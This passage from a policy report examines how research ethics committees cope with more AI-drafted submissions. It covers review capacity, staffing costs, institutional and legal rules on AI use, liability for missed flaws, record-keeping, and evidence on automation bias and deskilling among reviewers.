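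Committee members in England gave more than 75,000 unpaid hours in 2024, according to the Health Research Authority's *Performance report 2024-25*. Dividing that by the 3,869 studies reviewed across the whole UK gives about 19 hours per new study. This is the total for all the members involved, and it includes any time they spent on amendments. The true figure for England should be somewhat higher, because committees elsewhere in the UK handled some of those studies. If submissions doubled and the hours stayed the same, members would have fewer than ten hours per study.

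Decision times are weak evidence that a committee is coping. The Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026) gives a median of 29 days for commercial studies, one day less than in 2024, although submissions rose. That may reflect better organisation or less careful reading. To show which, the authority would also have to publish the hours reviewers spend on each study or how many serious problems they find.

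### Limiting what reaches the committee

A cap like NIH's would keep one prolific applicant from taking up too much of a committee's time. Forty protocols from one person would occupy the example committee for two months. A cap would not shorten the review of any protocol that got in, however, and it takes no account of merit or risk. An investigator whom NIH turns away can look for money elsewhere, but one who cannot get a required ethics review cannot start the study. Researchers might also get around a cap by packing several studies into one long protocol or applying in a colleague's name. Limiting how many protocols one person can have under review at once would be fairer, because any beyond the limit would have to wait but would still be reviewed.

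A committee could also require a named person to sponsor each protocol and answer for its contents. Thomas Harter, the IRB chair who had begun to see protocols in an unfamiliar style, told Kusterbeck that there has to be "a human signing off". If his board detects undisclosed AI writing, he wants it to ask the team to rewrite the text or state where they used AI. Requiring a sponsor doesn't reduce scrutiny, but a signature takes a second and won't slow anybody down. The requirement saves the committee time only if the sponsor must do something a model can't do for them, such as explain the study to a reviewer without notes. A sponsor who had to do that for 40 protocols would probably submit fewer.

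Screening a protocol before submission reduces the number of times it goes back and forth. This could save a lot of time at an institution like App State, where most applications need edits. In the earlier example, cutting second readings from one protocol in four to one in ten would reduce the load from 20 readings a month to 17.6. Rejecting incomplete applications on arrival also helps, though somebody still has to open them. Zurich's committee had 79 applications in 2025 that it declined to consider or that applicants withdrew, and it points out that these also used up resources. However, reviewers may rely too much on a screening that finds no problems, and easier preparation may bring in more submissions, which would use up some of the time saved.

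### Reading some protocols less closely

Sorting by risk already saves committees most of their time. In fiscal 2025, UCCS treated 61% of its submissions as exempt and 27% as expedited, and sent 2% to the full board. Use of the UK's proportionate review, a shorter route for studies with few ethical problems, grew by 12.3% in 2025, four times as fast as submissions overall. But sorting also means that fewer people read each protocol, and a mistake can put a risky study on the short route.

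Sweden may go further. In *En mer ändamålsenlig reglering av etikprövning av forskning som avser människor*, the parliament's education committee (Utbildningsutskottet) supports exempting some research on sensitive personal data from ethical approval. The institution carrying out the research would judge whether a study qualified, and it could ask for a voluntary review. This would remove whole studies from the queue, but it relies on institutions to classify their own work correctly. Figures from Zurich give some idea of how hard that is. In 2025, researchers asked its committee 343 times whether a project needed approval. The committee stated that 247 of the projects were outside its remit, and the other 96, or 28%, needed a proper application. Researchers probably ask mainly about doubtful cases, so the error rate across all studies would be lower, but institutions would have to decide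 those doubtful cases alone.

Approving a whole programme at once suits systems like the one at Explore Science. The committee reads one protocol closely and decides, for all the studies that follow, which tests the system may use, whom it may recruit, how much it may pay them, how many people may take part in total and which changes require a new submission. This could replace dozens of nearly identical reviews. But the committee would no longer judge whether each study was worth doing, and it might not notice that many small studies were drawing on the same people. The limit on total participants would partly address these problems. So would requiring a person to check and launch each study, as the Brisbane team did. Losing that judgment is more serious for animal research, because a committee has to ask whether each experiment justifies the animals it uses.

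A committee can approve low-risk studies quickly and audit a sample of them closely afterwards. Suppose it approves 200 a year this way, 10 of them have a serious flaw, and it audits 20 at random. On average it will find one of the flawed protocols, and it has about a one in three chance of finding none. Over several years, audits can show whether the quick route is working, and researchers may take more care if they know the committee might check their protocols. But an audit won't find flaws that could harm participants in the other 180 studies. That may be acceptable for anonymous surveys, where little can go wrong, but a committee needs to read a drug trial's protocol closely before the first dose.

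### Paying for more readers

Hiring more staff is the only one of these responses that increases the time available for reading. The University of Southern California's research protection office grew from 17 to 23 staff over five years, and the time from submission to approval fell by an average of 23%, according to USC's *HRPP Five Year Analysis* (2024). Other changes may have helped, but one would expect more staff to shorten approval times. Zurich has also added permanent scientific staff because of the number and complexity of its applications.

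Hosseini and colleagues cite annual IRB budgets of $294,916 to $2,517,398, depending on the number of studies and staff. One leading US centre told them that its board cost about $4.5 million in 2024. AAHRPP's *Metrics on HRPP Performance* explains that the published range comes from reports that accredited organisations send to their accreditor. The range may therefore not represent boards without accreditation.

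If costs rise in proportion to capacity, going from 20 protocols a month to 22 would cost about $29,000 a year at the bottom of the published range and $252,000 at the top. For a committee that receives 19 protocols a month, this would cut the average time to a decision from a month to about ten days. But a small office can't buy capacity in such small increments. $29,000 would hardly pay for one full-time employee, and a one-person office that hires someone doubles its staff. Hosseini and colleagues also note that funding for oversight is falling in several countries, including the United States.

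New staff can take over checking and correspondence, but the committee still needs members to make the judgments. England relies on nearly 900 volunteers for this, and finding another hundred suitable people may be harder than paying for another office. Zurich pays its members, which cost about 508,000 Swiss francs in 2025 out of a total of 2.37 million. Fees from applicants brought in 1.36 million. Charging for each submission helps to pay for readers and replaces some of the deterrent that is lost when drafting tools make proposals easier to write, although it would be hardest on people without a grant, such as a student who wants to run a small survey.

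## What do current rules say about AI in submissions and reviews, and who answers for mistakes?

Few binding rules mention the use of AI to write or review submissions. In November 2025, Pahlevan-Ibrekic told Kusterbeck that no US federal standard governed researchers' use of AI to develop studies, so institutions had to set their own limits. Two months later, Hosseini and colleagues described the guidance from government agencies, professional bodies and universities as minimal for both applicants and committees. But the older rules on who may approve a study still apply, and they limit what a committee can delegate to a model.

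### What institutions ask of applicants

Ohio University's *Guidance on Use of AI for the IRB Submission Process* lets researchers draft with generative AI as they see fit, within the university's information security standards. The university encourages them to be open about it and judges every submission by the same criteria.

Ohio University describes several problems with AI-generated submissions. Some generated answers to its question about how the team will obtain consent and prevent coercion explained why these things matter but not what the team would do. Researchers who generated answers one question at a time often listed different procedures in different places. Model-generated consent forms often lacked required elements or listed the wrong office for participants to contact. The university warns that such errors lead to more comments from its review office and possibly extra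 rounds of revision.

San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* sets no limits on drafting either. Its list of problems matches Ohio's almost word for word, including the remark about consent answers, so the two documents are not independent evidence. Neither gives figures, and both still refer to Google Bard, a name Google has since dropped. Current models may produce fewer contradictions, especially if the researcher gives them the whole form at once.

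Of the two universities, only San Diego State warns that submissions may get greater scrutiny if the researchers used generative AI. That is reasonable given the errors, but an applicant who admits to using a model could face a harder review than one who conceals it.

Application requirements also differ. Emplify Health-Gundersen's form includes a question about whether the researchers used AI to write the protocol. In May 2026, the University of Michigan added questions to its application about the use of AI in conducting the study. Under the university's *AI Use in Human Research Studies*, a researcher who used a model only to draft documents selects "No use of AI technology, or use limited to supporting tasks", so the board cannot learn from this answer whether a model wrote the section on risks. Before submitting a protocol at Regis College, the investigator and an adviser must sign a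 pledge to follow the college's AI policy.

Asking only whether applicants used AI is of limited use, because a "yes" could mean that a model corrected the grammar or that it chose the stopping rule. Pahlevan-Ibrekic thinks institutions should ask how, and how much, AI influenced the design. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that applicants could attach the model's output when the model did more than define terms, check grammar or improve readability. In the painkiller trial, the board could then see that a model wrote the paragraph on night-time breathing checks and that the surgeon had not edited it. But the attachments would give the board more to read, and Hosseini and colleagues accept that some undisclosed use will be impossible to detect.

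NIH does not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas, but this position applies to funding, not ethics approval. The Common Rule does not require originality, so an IRB can approve a study whose idea came from a model if the study meets the usual criteria. But a researcher who tells her IRB that most of the plan came from a model should make sure this is consistent with what she told NIH.

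In the United Kingdom, the Health Research Authority promises in its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026) to clarify what it expects of researchers who use AI, possibly including those who use it to write protocols. The plan runs to 2028, and universities have their own guidance in the meantime. Newcastle University's *Ethics Guidance Note* allows applicants to generate text for the ethics form but reminds them that applying is meant to make them reflect, and that they should be ready to answer reviewers' questions about the design.

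### Which acts the US rules reserve for members

The Common Rule does not mention AI, but it does specify who must review a study. Either a quorum must approve the study by majority vote, or the chair or a chosen member must carry out an expedited review. In both cases, the IRB must "determine" that the study meets every applicable criterion. The FDA's separate rules require the same majority vote.

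The text clearly implies that a member must be human, though it does not state this. For example, it describes members by their profession and background, and requires one to have no immediate family member with a tie to the institution. Hosseini and colleagues want federal rules to specify that AI cannot vote or count towards a quorum, though they know of no board that has tried either. This amendment would probably only confirm what the rule already implies.

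The Common Rule does not forbid using a model to summarise a protocol or draft a determination. It does not specify how members must prepare or require each of them to read the whole protocol. A board that read a model's summary of the sleep study, discussed the study and voted would meet the voting requirement. If members simply adopted the model's sentence that the risks were reasonable, it is less clear that the board would have made the required finding. Arguably, a board has not determined something it never considered, but a regulator might be satisfied with a valid vote.

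The argument is stronger for expedited review, where the rule assigns the review to one or more named people. If a study's only reviewer approves it based on a model's report, it is hard to argue that she reviewed it. The argument is weakest for exempt studies, because the Common Rule does not specify who must decide that a study is exempt. An institution could therefore give a model a larger role here than in other reviews without contradicting the text. Exempt studies make up most of the submissions at some boards, such as UCCS, and a study wrongly classed as exempt may never reach a board member.

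The animal and biosafety rules lead to similar conclusions. An animal protocol needs a designated member's review or a committee vote. An institutional biosafety committee cannot currently delegate approval even to one of its own members, so it cannot delegate approval to a model.

Confidentiality law may prohibit uses of AI that the approval rules permit. Newcastle University tells its ethics reviewers to work manually, because using AI tools would be inappropriate on data protection and confidentiality grounds and could in some cases breach statutory requirements. A secure system run by the university might remove much of this objection, but the instruction makes no exception for one.

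### What officials and accreditors have advised

Most official advice on AI and ethics committees concerns studies that involve AI, such as a trial of diagnostic software, and has little to do with whether a committee may use a model to read the protocol. A typical example is *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), by the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised HHS on research with people. The paper responds to ten questions, all about AI research, including when the people whose data train a model count as human subjects.

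SACHRP can't update that advice, because HHS terminated the committee on March 31, 2025. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees IRBs, has also shrunk. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that cuts in spring 2025 left it with about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength. According to Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026), the office also lost its director and had not followed up on a change it announced in June 2025. Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, call on agencies such as OHRP to write guidance on AI for investigators and IRBs, but with so few staff, OHRP may take a long time to do so.

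By November 2025, AAHRPP, which accredits research protection programmes, had held a webinar on using AI to support IRB reviews. The webinar may influence practice, but it doesn't set an accreditation standard. *Educational Resources*, from Harvard's clinical research support centre, Harvard Catalyst, includes a more practical guide, also voluntary, to bringing an AI expert onto a board. The expert might advise the board on whether, when and how to use AI for sorting and pre-review.

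In September 2026, the World Health Organization (WHO) published a report calling for stronger ethics oversight of AI-related health research. According to Business Standard, the report covers studies that use AI to analyse data or for tasks such as developing hypotheses, as well as studies of the AI tools themselves. WHO says that ethics committees may need more expertise, training and resources to assess such work. The newspaper mentions no advice on committees using models for their own reviews, but a short news story could easily omit it. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (techinhsr newsletter, 2026) describes non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research, which a forum under the European Commission updated in May.

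British committees that review health research must follow procedures approved by their appointing authority and answer to that authority for doing so, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee* (2026). An authority could therefore make advice on members' use of AI binding by adding it to these procedures. The 2026 plan offers committee members training and support for reviewing studies that involve AI, but it does not propose such a change to the procedures.

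The UK has gone furthest in discussing reviewers' own use of AI in animal research, which the Home Office licenses and local review bodies examine. Sally Robinson, who chairs the government's advisory Animals in Science Committee, wrote to the responsible minister in February that there were no clear rules or norms on generative AI in ethical review documents (Robinson, 2026, *Generative AI in animals in science*). She lists possible uses for review bodies and inspectors, from checking applications against a list of criteria to an initial analysis of harms and benefits, but stresses that the committee endorses none of them. She also cites hallucination rates from a general leaderboard, ranging from 1 in 200 responses for the most reliable leading models to almost a third for the least reliable. The rates for licence applications could be quite different.

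In a July reply, the minister, Lord Hanson, agreed to commission expert advice from the committee to inform any future guidance (Hanson, 2026). Until then, the regulator will write to remind research establishments that they remain responsible for the quality and accuracy of submissions prepared with AI.

### Who answers for a mistake

Brian Earp, who worked on the Chat-IRB proposal, asked in Kusterbeck's article who is ultimately responsible if the AI misses something important. The model cannot be responsible because, as Hosseini and colleagues point out, it has no legal or moral capacity. Responsibility stays with people and institutions, but the policies do little to divide it among them.

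Suppose the surgeon's model leaves out the sleeping-pill interaction, the office's model misses the gap, and a board member relies on a third model's summary, which also omits the interaction. The board approves the trial. A patient then takes her usual sleeping pill with the higher dose, stops breathing for several minutes and suffers brain damage.

The surgeon has the least excuse, because she chose the drug and could have looked up its interactions. San Diego State tells its researchers "Own what you submit", whatever produced the text, and Resnik and colleagues also want researchers to take full responsibility for their submissions. As a doctor, she also has duties to her patient that the board's approval does not remove.

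The office staff had a narrower task. If they only had to check that the documents were complete and consistent, they may have done it properly. If the office told the board that its software also screened for safety problems, members had some reason to rely on the result, and the office would bear more responsibility. An employer is normally liable for its staff's negligence at work, so a claim over their mistake would usually be against the institution.

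For the board member, much would depend on what a careful reviewer of a painkiller trial does. That probably includes checking known interactions, and a summary from a model doesn't change that. Disclosure could make the member's position worse. Hosseini and colleagues ask whether it creates extra duties for reviewers. If the surgeon had stated that a model wrote the section on risks and the member read it no more closely than usual, the patient's lawyer would ask why.

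The institution answers to the government for following the Common Rule, and a federal agency can suspend or end support for a project after a serious failure. An institution that uses a commercial board keeps its duties under the rule. The board must also comply, and the two must document who is responsible for what. That document would be a sensible place to specify who checks a model's output. Whether the model's developer shares any liability would depend on the product, the contract and local law.

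None of this compensates the patient. For a study with more than minimal risk, the Common Rule requires the consent form to explain whether compensation or treatment is available after an injury, but does not require anyone to offer compensation. The form also may not ask her to give up her right to sue for negligence. If she sues, she will generally have to prove that someone's carelessness caused her injury. To win against the board, she would have to show that a proper review would have found the interaction and changed the trial.

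Blame can fall on more than one party, as it did after Ellen Roche's death, and cause can be hard to establish. Hosseini and colleagues also cite a melanoma vaccine trial in Oklahoma in 2000 and attribute 26 deaths to failures that the IRB should have prevented, including poor checks for contamination and poor tracking of doses. But the participants had a cancer that is often fatal, so the death count alone does not show how many deaths the failures caused.

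Telling everyone that they remain responsible also doesn't specify what each person must check. Hosseini and colleagues point to papers that journals retracted after authors, editors and peer reviewers had missed AI-generated errors in them. Each could have assumed that another had looked, a habit Harter also describes between investigators and IRBs. A more useful rule for the painkiller trial would require the surgeon, and then a named board member with medical training, to compare the risk section with the drug's current label and sign for that comparison. If the interaction still got through, it would be clear who had missed it.

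### What the records would show

After the patient's injury, an investigator would want to know who considered the drug's interactions and when. The Common Rule requires minutes that show attendance, the board's actions and the number of members voting for, against and abstaining. The minutes must also give the reasons for requiring changes or refusing a study, and summarise the discussion of disputed issues. They need not explain an approval that nobody disputed. If no member mentioned the sleeping pill, the minutes could omit it and still meet every requirement.

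Expedited reviews can leave even less of a record. The rule requires a written rationale when a reviewer decides that a type of study on HHS's list carries more than minimal risk, but not when she agrees that the risk is minimal. A reviewer who accepts a model's classification without thinking about it may therefore leave the same record as one who spent an hour assessing the risk.

| Question after an injury | Record that would help | Does the Common Rule require it? |
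|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the section on risks? | Applicant's disclosure, with the model's output attached | No |
| What did the office's model flag, and who dismissed it? | Saved output, with the model's version and the staff's response | Not specifically |
| What did the reviewer notice unaided? | Notes dated before she opened the model's report | No |
| How did the board vote? | Minutes with attendance and vote totals | Yes |
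| Why did the board approve the study? | Minutes with reasons | Only in part |

A group of NHS hospitals in northern England has started keeping some records of this kind. *Use of Microsoft Copilot Within Research for the Review of Study Documentation* (Cox, 2026) sets out the procedure for studies that the group sponsors, or takes overall responsibility for. The procedure covers the sponsor's own checks, not an ethics committee's review. Staff may use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise sections of a protocol, compare versions and find unclear wording, but not to replace the risk assessment or the consideration of ethics. They need the investigator's permission first, and a person must check all the output.

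Staff must also record that they used Copilot to review a protocol or consent form. Cox supplies a sample log entry stating that Copilot supported summarising and clarity checks and that a sponsor representative "reviewed and verified" all outputs. An auditor could learn from the entry that somebody used the tool and accepted responsibility for the result, but staff could paste the same sentence into every log, however long they spent checking. An appendix recommends asking Copilot for the section numbers behind its output and filing evidence of decisions, which would give an auditor more to examine.

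An IRB could keep the prompt, the documents supplied, the model version and the full output, and have the reviewer note which points she checked against the protocol and which she rejected. The version matters because an updated model may give a different answer to the same prompt. These files would need the same confidentiality protections as the submission. The Common Rule requires IRBs to keep records of a study for at least three years after it ends, and an IRB could sensibly keep the model's output for as long.

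Full records for every survey would be excessive, so an office might reserve them for studies with more than minimal risk. It would also need more than computer logs, which can show that a member had the protocol open for 40 minutes but not whether she was reading it or looking for the passages the model had already flagged.

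## Do reviewers still judge for themselves when a model has read the protocol first?

A model that reads a protocol before a committee member does could affect her judgment through automation bias, framing or deskilling. These work over different periods and need different remedies, though people often discuss them together.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to raise a concern, without checking independently. It can affect the review of a single protocol, as when a member reading the lecturer's sleep study sees no warning from the model about the journey home and doesn't think about it. Framing affects what the whole committee discusses, as when a summary of that study leaves out the lecturer's power over her students. Deskilling, the loss of an ability through relying on a tool to do the work, would take years. A member who always starts from a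 model's list of concerns may become worse at finding them herself, and a new member may never learn how.

Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) favour using models, but in *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review* they accept that members may engage less deeply if they believe an AI system has already done most of the work, and that ethical skill could gradually erode. No published experiment appears to have tested any of the three effects on members of an oversight committee. The nearest evidence comes from doctors who read scans or diagnose written cases with AI, and from computer scientists who review each other's papers.

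### Wrong advice and false reassurance

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced ones, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

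The experimenters chose the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI product, and they made nearly a third of the later ones wrong. They did not report any results to patients. The experiment therefore shows that experts can follow bad advice, but it does not estimate how often they would do so at work.

A tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme examined 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, and eye-tracking showed that they fixated on the images slightly less often. On healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, the readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39%,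 up from 21% unaided.

The study was small, and the tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers because the team had deliberately chosen cases it got wrong. The readers also worked fast, spending a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the study. A committee member may spend hours on a protocol, so she has more chances to notice an omission but also more reason to want a shortcut.

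The task also differs because a cancer is somewhere in the image, whereas nothing in a protocol that omits the journey home points to the omission. A member finds that problem by imagining a student's week. If she would never have done so, it makes no difference that the model missed the problem too, but if she would have, a tidy list of other concerns might be enough to stop her.

A trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues comes closer to protocol review because the participants had to reason from text. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group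 with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the entire loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points in those cases.

All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. About 70% consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training evidently did not make them immune to flawed advice, though Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped. The trial also had no group working without a model. Some of the 14-point difference may come from the benefit of good advice, so the physicians given flawed advice did not necessarily do worse than they would have done alone.

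The trial gives committees reason to be wary of recommendations that are specific and wrong, such as a report that puts the sleep study in the expedited category. It is a weaker guide to what happens when a report leaves something out, or to the many ethical questions that, unlike a diagnosis, have no right answer.

### What a reviewer and a model catch together

A reviewer can be affected by automation bias and still do better with a model than without one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 70% of serious flaws. She then gets a model that flags 80% of them, and she acts on every correct flag. If she reads as closely as before, and the flaws the model misses are no harder for her than the others, she catches 70% of the remaining 20%, for a total of 80% + 14% = 94%. If the lack of a flag reassures her so much that she catches only 10% of what the model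 missed, the total is 80% + 2% = 82%.

If the model's sensitivity is *s* and the reviewer catches a share *r* of the flaws the model misses, together they catch a share *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r* of all the flaws.

| Model's sensitivity | Reviewer alone | Pair, if she catches 70% of what the model misses | Pair, if she catches 10% of what the model misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 85% | 55% |
| 67% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
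| 80% | 70% | 94% | 82% |

With the weaker model, the careless pair catches 55% of flaws, fewer than the 70% the reviewer caught alone. The pair matches the reviewer alone when *s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*) = 0.7, which gives *s* = 2/3. Below that sensitivity, the office would catch more flaws by switching the model off, unless it could get the reviewer to read more carefully.

Participants can also be worse off even when the reviewer catches more flaws in total. Out of 100 flaws, the 80% model flags 80. The reviewer alone would have caught 56 of those, so she gains 24. Of the 20 that the model misses, she would have caught 14 alone and now catches 2, so she loses 12. Participants are worse off if the lost flaws are on average more than twice as harmful as the gained ones. This could happen, because a model is likely to be better at finding a wrong number in a consent form than a drug interaction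 that no document mentions.

The assumption that people act on every correct flag is also optimistic. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI was the first reader and a person was the second. The second readers missed 45 cancers in 1,760 observations, including 13 that the AI had correctly flagged and the person dismissed. Sánchez also describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%, so the physicians mostly didn't benefit from what it got right.

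If the reviewer in the example acts on 90% of the model's correct flags and catches 10% of the problems it misses, the break-even sensitivity rises from 67% to 75%. If she acts on only 70% of the correct flags, even a model that flags every problem only brings her back to the 70% she catches without it.

The most important figure may be the 70% of serious flaws that reviewers are assumed to catch alone. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. Nobody knows the true figure for an oversight committee, and one inserted flaw in one field is little evidence of it. But if reviewers alone catch only 20% of serious flaws, the break-even sensitivity falls to about 11%, and almost any working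 model would help.

The 10% is probably too pessimistic, at least as an average. On cancers that the tool missed, Taib and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 71% for readers working alone and 39% for readers using the tool. Those values give a break-even sensitivity of about 52%. This is a rough estimate, because readers working alone might have done better or worse on the cancers that the tool caught.

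The best evidence that readers can perform better with AI assistance is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez also reviews. Among nearly 106,000 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which would be expected to rise if readers missed more cases, were no more common in the AI group. Automation bias may well have occurred, but the tool was good enough to outweigh it. A committee that adopted a model would find it much harder to learn whether the same was true, because it would have nothing as reliable as a later cancer diagnosis to reveal the flaws it had missed.

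### When the applicant and the committee use similar models

The calculation treats the model's sensitivity as fixed, but sensitivity depends on which flaws reach the office, and those may change once applicants have a similar model.

Suppose a set of draft protocols contains 100 serious flaws. The applicants run their drafts through a model that finds 80, and they fix those. The office then runs the same model with similar instructions. Nearly all of the remaining 20 flaws are of kinds the model misses, so it will find few of them, even though its measured sensitivity on unscreened drafts is still 80%. The applicants' check did a lot of good, but the office's adds almost nothing except reassurance. A reviewer who trusts it may catch 2 of the 20 flaws when she could have caught 14.

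Drafting with a model can have a similar effect. If most published sleep studies never mention how participants got home, a model drafting such a study will tend to leave out the journey, and a model reviewing it will not flag the omission as unusual. Reviewing with a model from another developer should help somewhat, but developers train on much of the same public text.

There is little direct evidence for shared blind spots. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares 75,800 reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and finds that fully AI-generated reviews of different papers resembled each other more than the other reviews did, with an average similarity of 0.486 against 0.467. The difference is small, and it concerns what the reviews contain, not which flaws they miss. In the dermatology study, most models gave their own proposals full marks,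 which also suggests shared blind spots, but that test was small.

An office could measure how much two models' misses overlap by running both on the same set of flawed protocols. If each catches 80% of the flaws and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 4 flaws in 100. If they miss the same flaws, that number rises to 20.

### A summary that everyone reads

Committees have several members partly because one may notice what the others overlook. A shared summary can weaken this protection even when no member is especially careless. In a hypothetical committee of five, each member has a 30% chance of noticing from the protocol that the lecturer has power over her participants. If they read it separately, the chance that at least one notices is 83%. If they all rely on a summary that omits the fact, and each has only a 5% chance of discovering it elsewhere, the chance falls to 23%.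 Framing is therefore a problem for the whole group, but one diligent member who reads the original can solve much of it.

Models also weight some subjects more heavily than others. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) cites research showing that AI reviewers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty. Similarly, a model's report to a committee might have three paragraphs on the sample size and one line on whether students feel free to refuse. Even if every statement in it were true, the report could lead the committee to spend most of the meeting on statistics.

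The largest relevant experiment is somewhat reassuring. In 2026, ICML, another machine-learning conference, randomly assigned some of its papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to evaluate papers or draft reviews. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer. If reading a paper with a model's help strongly pushed reviewers towards approval or rejection, the acceptance rates and average scores should have differed more.

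They could stay the same, however, if the models led some reviewers to overlook a fault and others to find one. The experiment also compared policies rather than model use itself, and the groups differed less than their policies did, because some reviewers broke the ban. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model. Reviewers under either policy were supposed to read the whole paper, and each chose how to use a model, whereas a committee might give every member the same summary in place of a very long protocol. The African system that condenses 1,000 pages into 20 is much more likely to frame a decision than any use of a model that ICML allowed.

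### Deskilling

The most cited study on deskilling comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. As Sánchez describes it, they compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after, 1,443 in all. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

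This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the decline. It also covered only three months. If the AI did cause the doctors to find less, they may have become less vigilant without losing any skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between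 patients, that final share was not significantly different from the first.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when they worked without it, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using the tool. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Since the AI did not improve their results while they had it, they may never have relied on it much.

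Neither study's findings transfer easily to a committee. Finding a polyp is a visual task, and a doctor who performs hundreds of colonoscopies practises it constantly. A volunteer member may read a few dozen protocols a year and rarely learns whether she missed anything. She could lose her skill faster than an endoscopist because she practises less, or she may have less skill to lose. The greatest risk is probably to new members. Many learn by reading a protocol, writing down their concerns and finding out at the meeting what more experienced colleagues saw. If the model supplies the concerns, a new member can take part competently from her first meeting without ever having come up with her own.

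The Polish study is most relevant to offices that plan to use models for some protocols and not others. For example, an office might keep animal protocols with sensitive details away from the model and assume that members will read those as carefully as before. If the Polish result is real, that assumption could be wrong.

### Committees already rely on other people's reading

The strongest reply to these worries is that no committee now works from five independent readings. Members rely on staff summaries and lead reviewers, and may only have skimmed the protocol. A lead reviewer interested in statistics will frame the discussion around statistics. People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy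 by a similar amount in both cases.

This reply is right about framing in general, and a fair test would compare a model's summary with the staff summary it replaces, not with an ideal committee whose members all read everything. But a model still differs from a lead reviewer in two ways. Colleagues can ask a lead reviewer at the meeting whether she considered the journey home, and learn that she did not. Lead reviewers also vary, so one who overlooks the power of lecturers over students will present only some of the year's protocols, while a model with that weakness will summarise all of them.

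Porsdam Mann and colleagues also expect models to save time by handling early checks, freeing members to concentrate on complex, sensitive or high-risk cases. If a model finds the mismatch between five nights and three, the committee can spend those ten minutes discussing whether course credit is fair. This is plausible, and is the best argument for using models in pre-review.

But there is very little evidence that reviewers spend the time they save on harder questions. Reviewers at ICML who used models reported spending less time and writing better reviews, but those are their own impressions, and Kim and colleagues found no change in decisions. MASAI cut the reading workload sharply without harming detection, so saving time can be safe, but the trial doesn't show how the radiologists used the time they saved. A committee with a backlog would probably use it to read more protocols, and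 a volunteer might reasonably spend less time on review.

A committee could find out by recording what it discusses about each protocol, and for how long, before and after it adopts a model. If the time moves to harder questions, the minutes should show more discussion of risk and fairness and less of paperwork, and members should raise more concerns that were not in the model's report.

### Which safeguards would work

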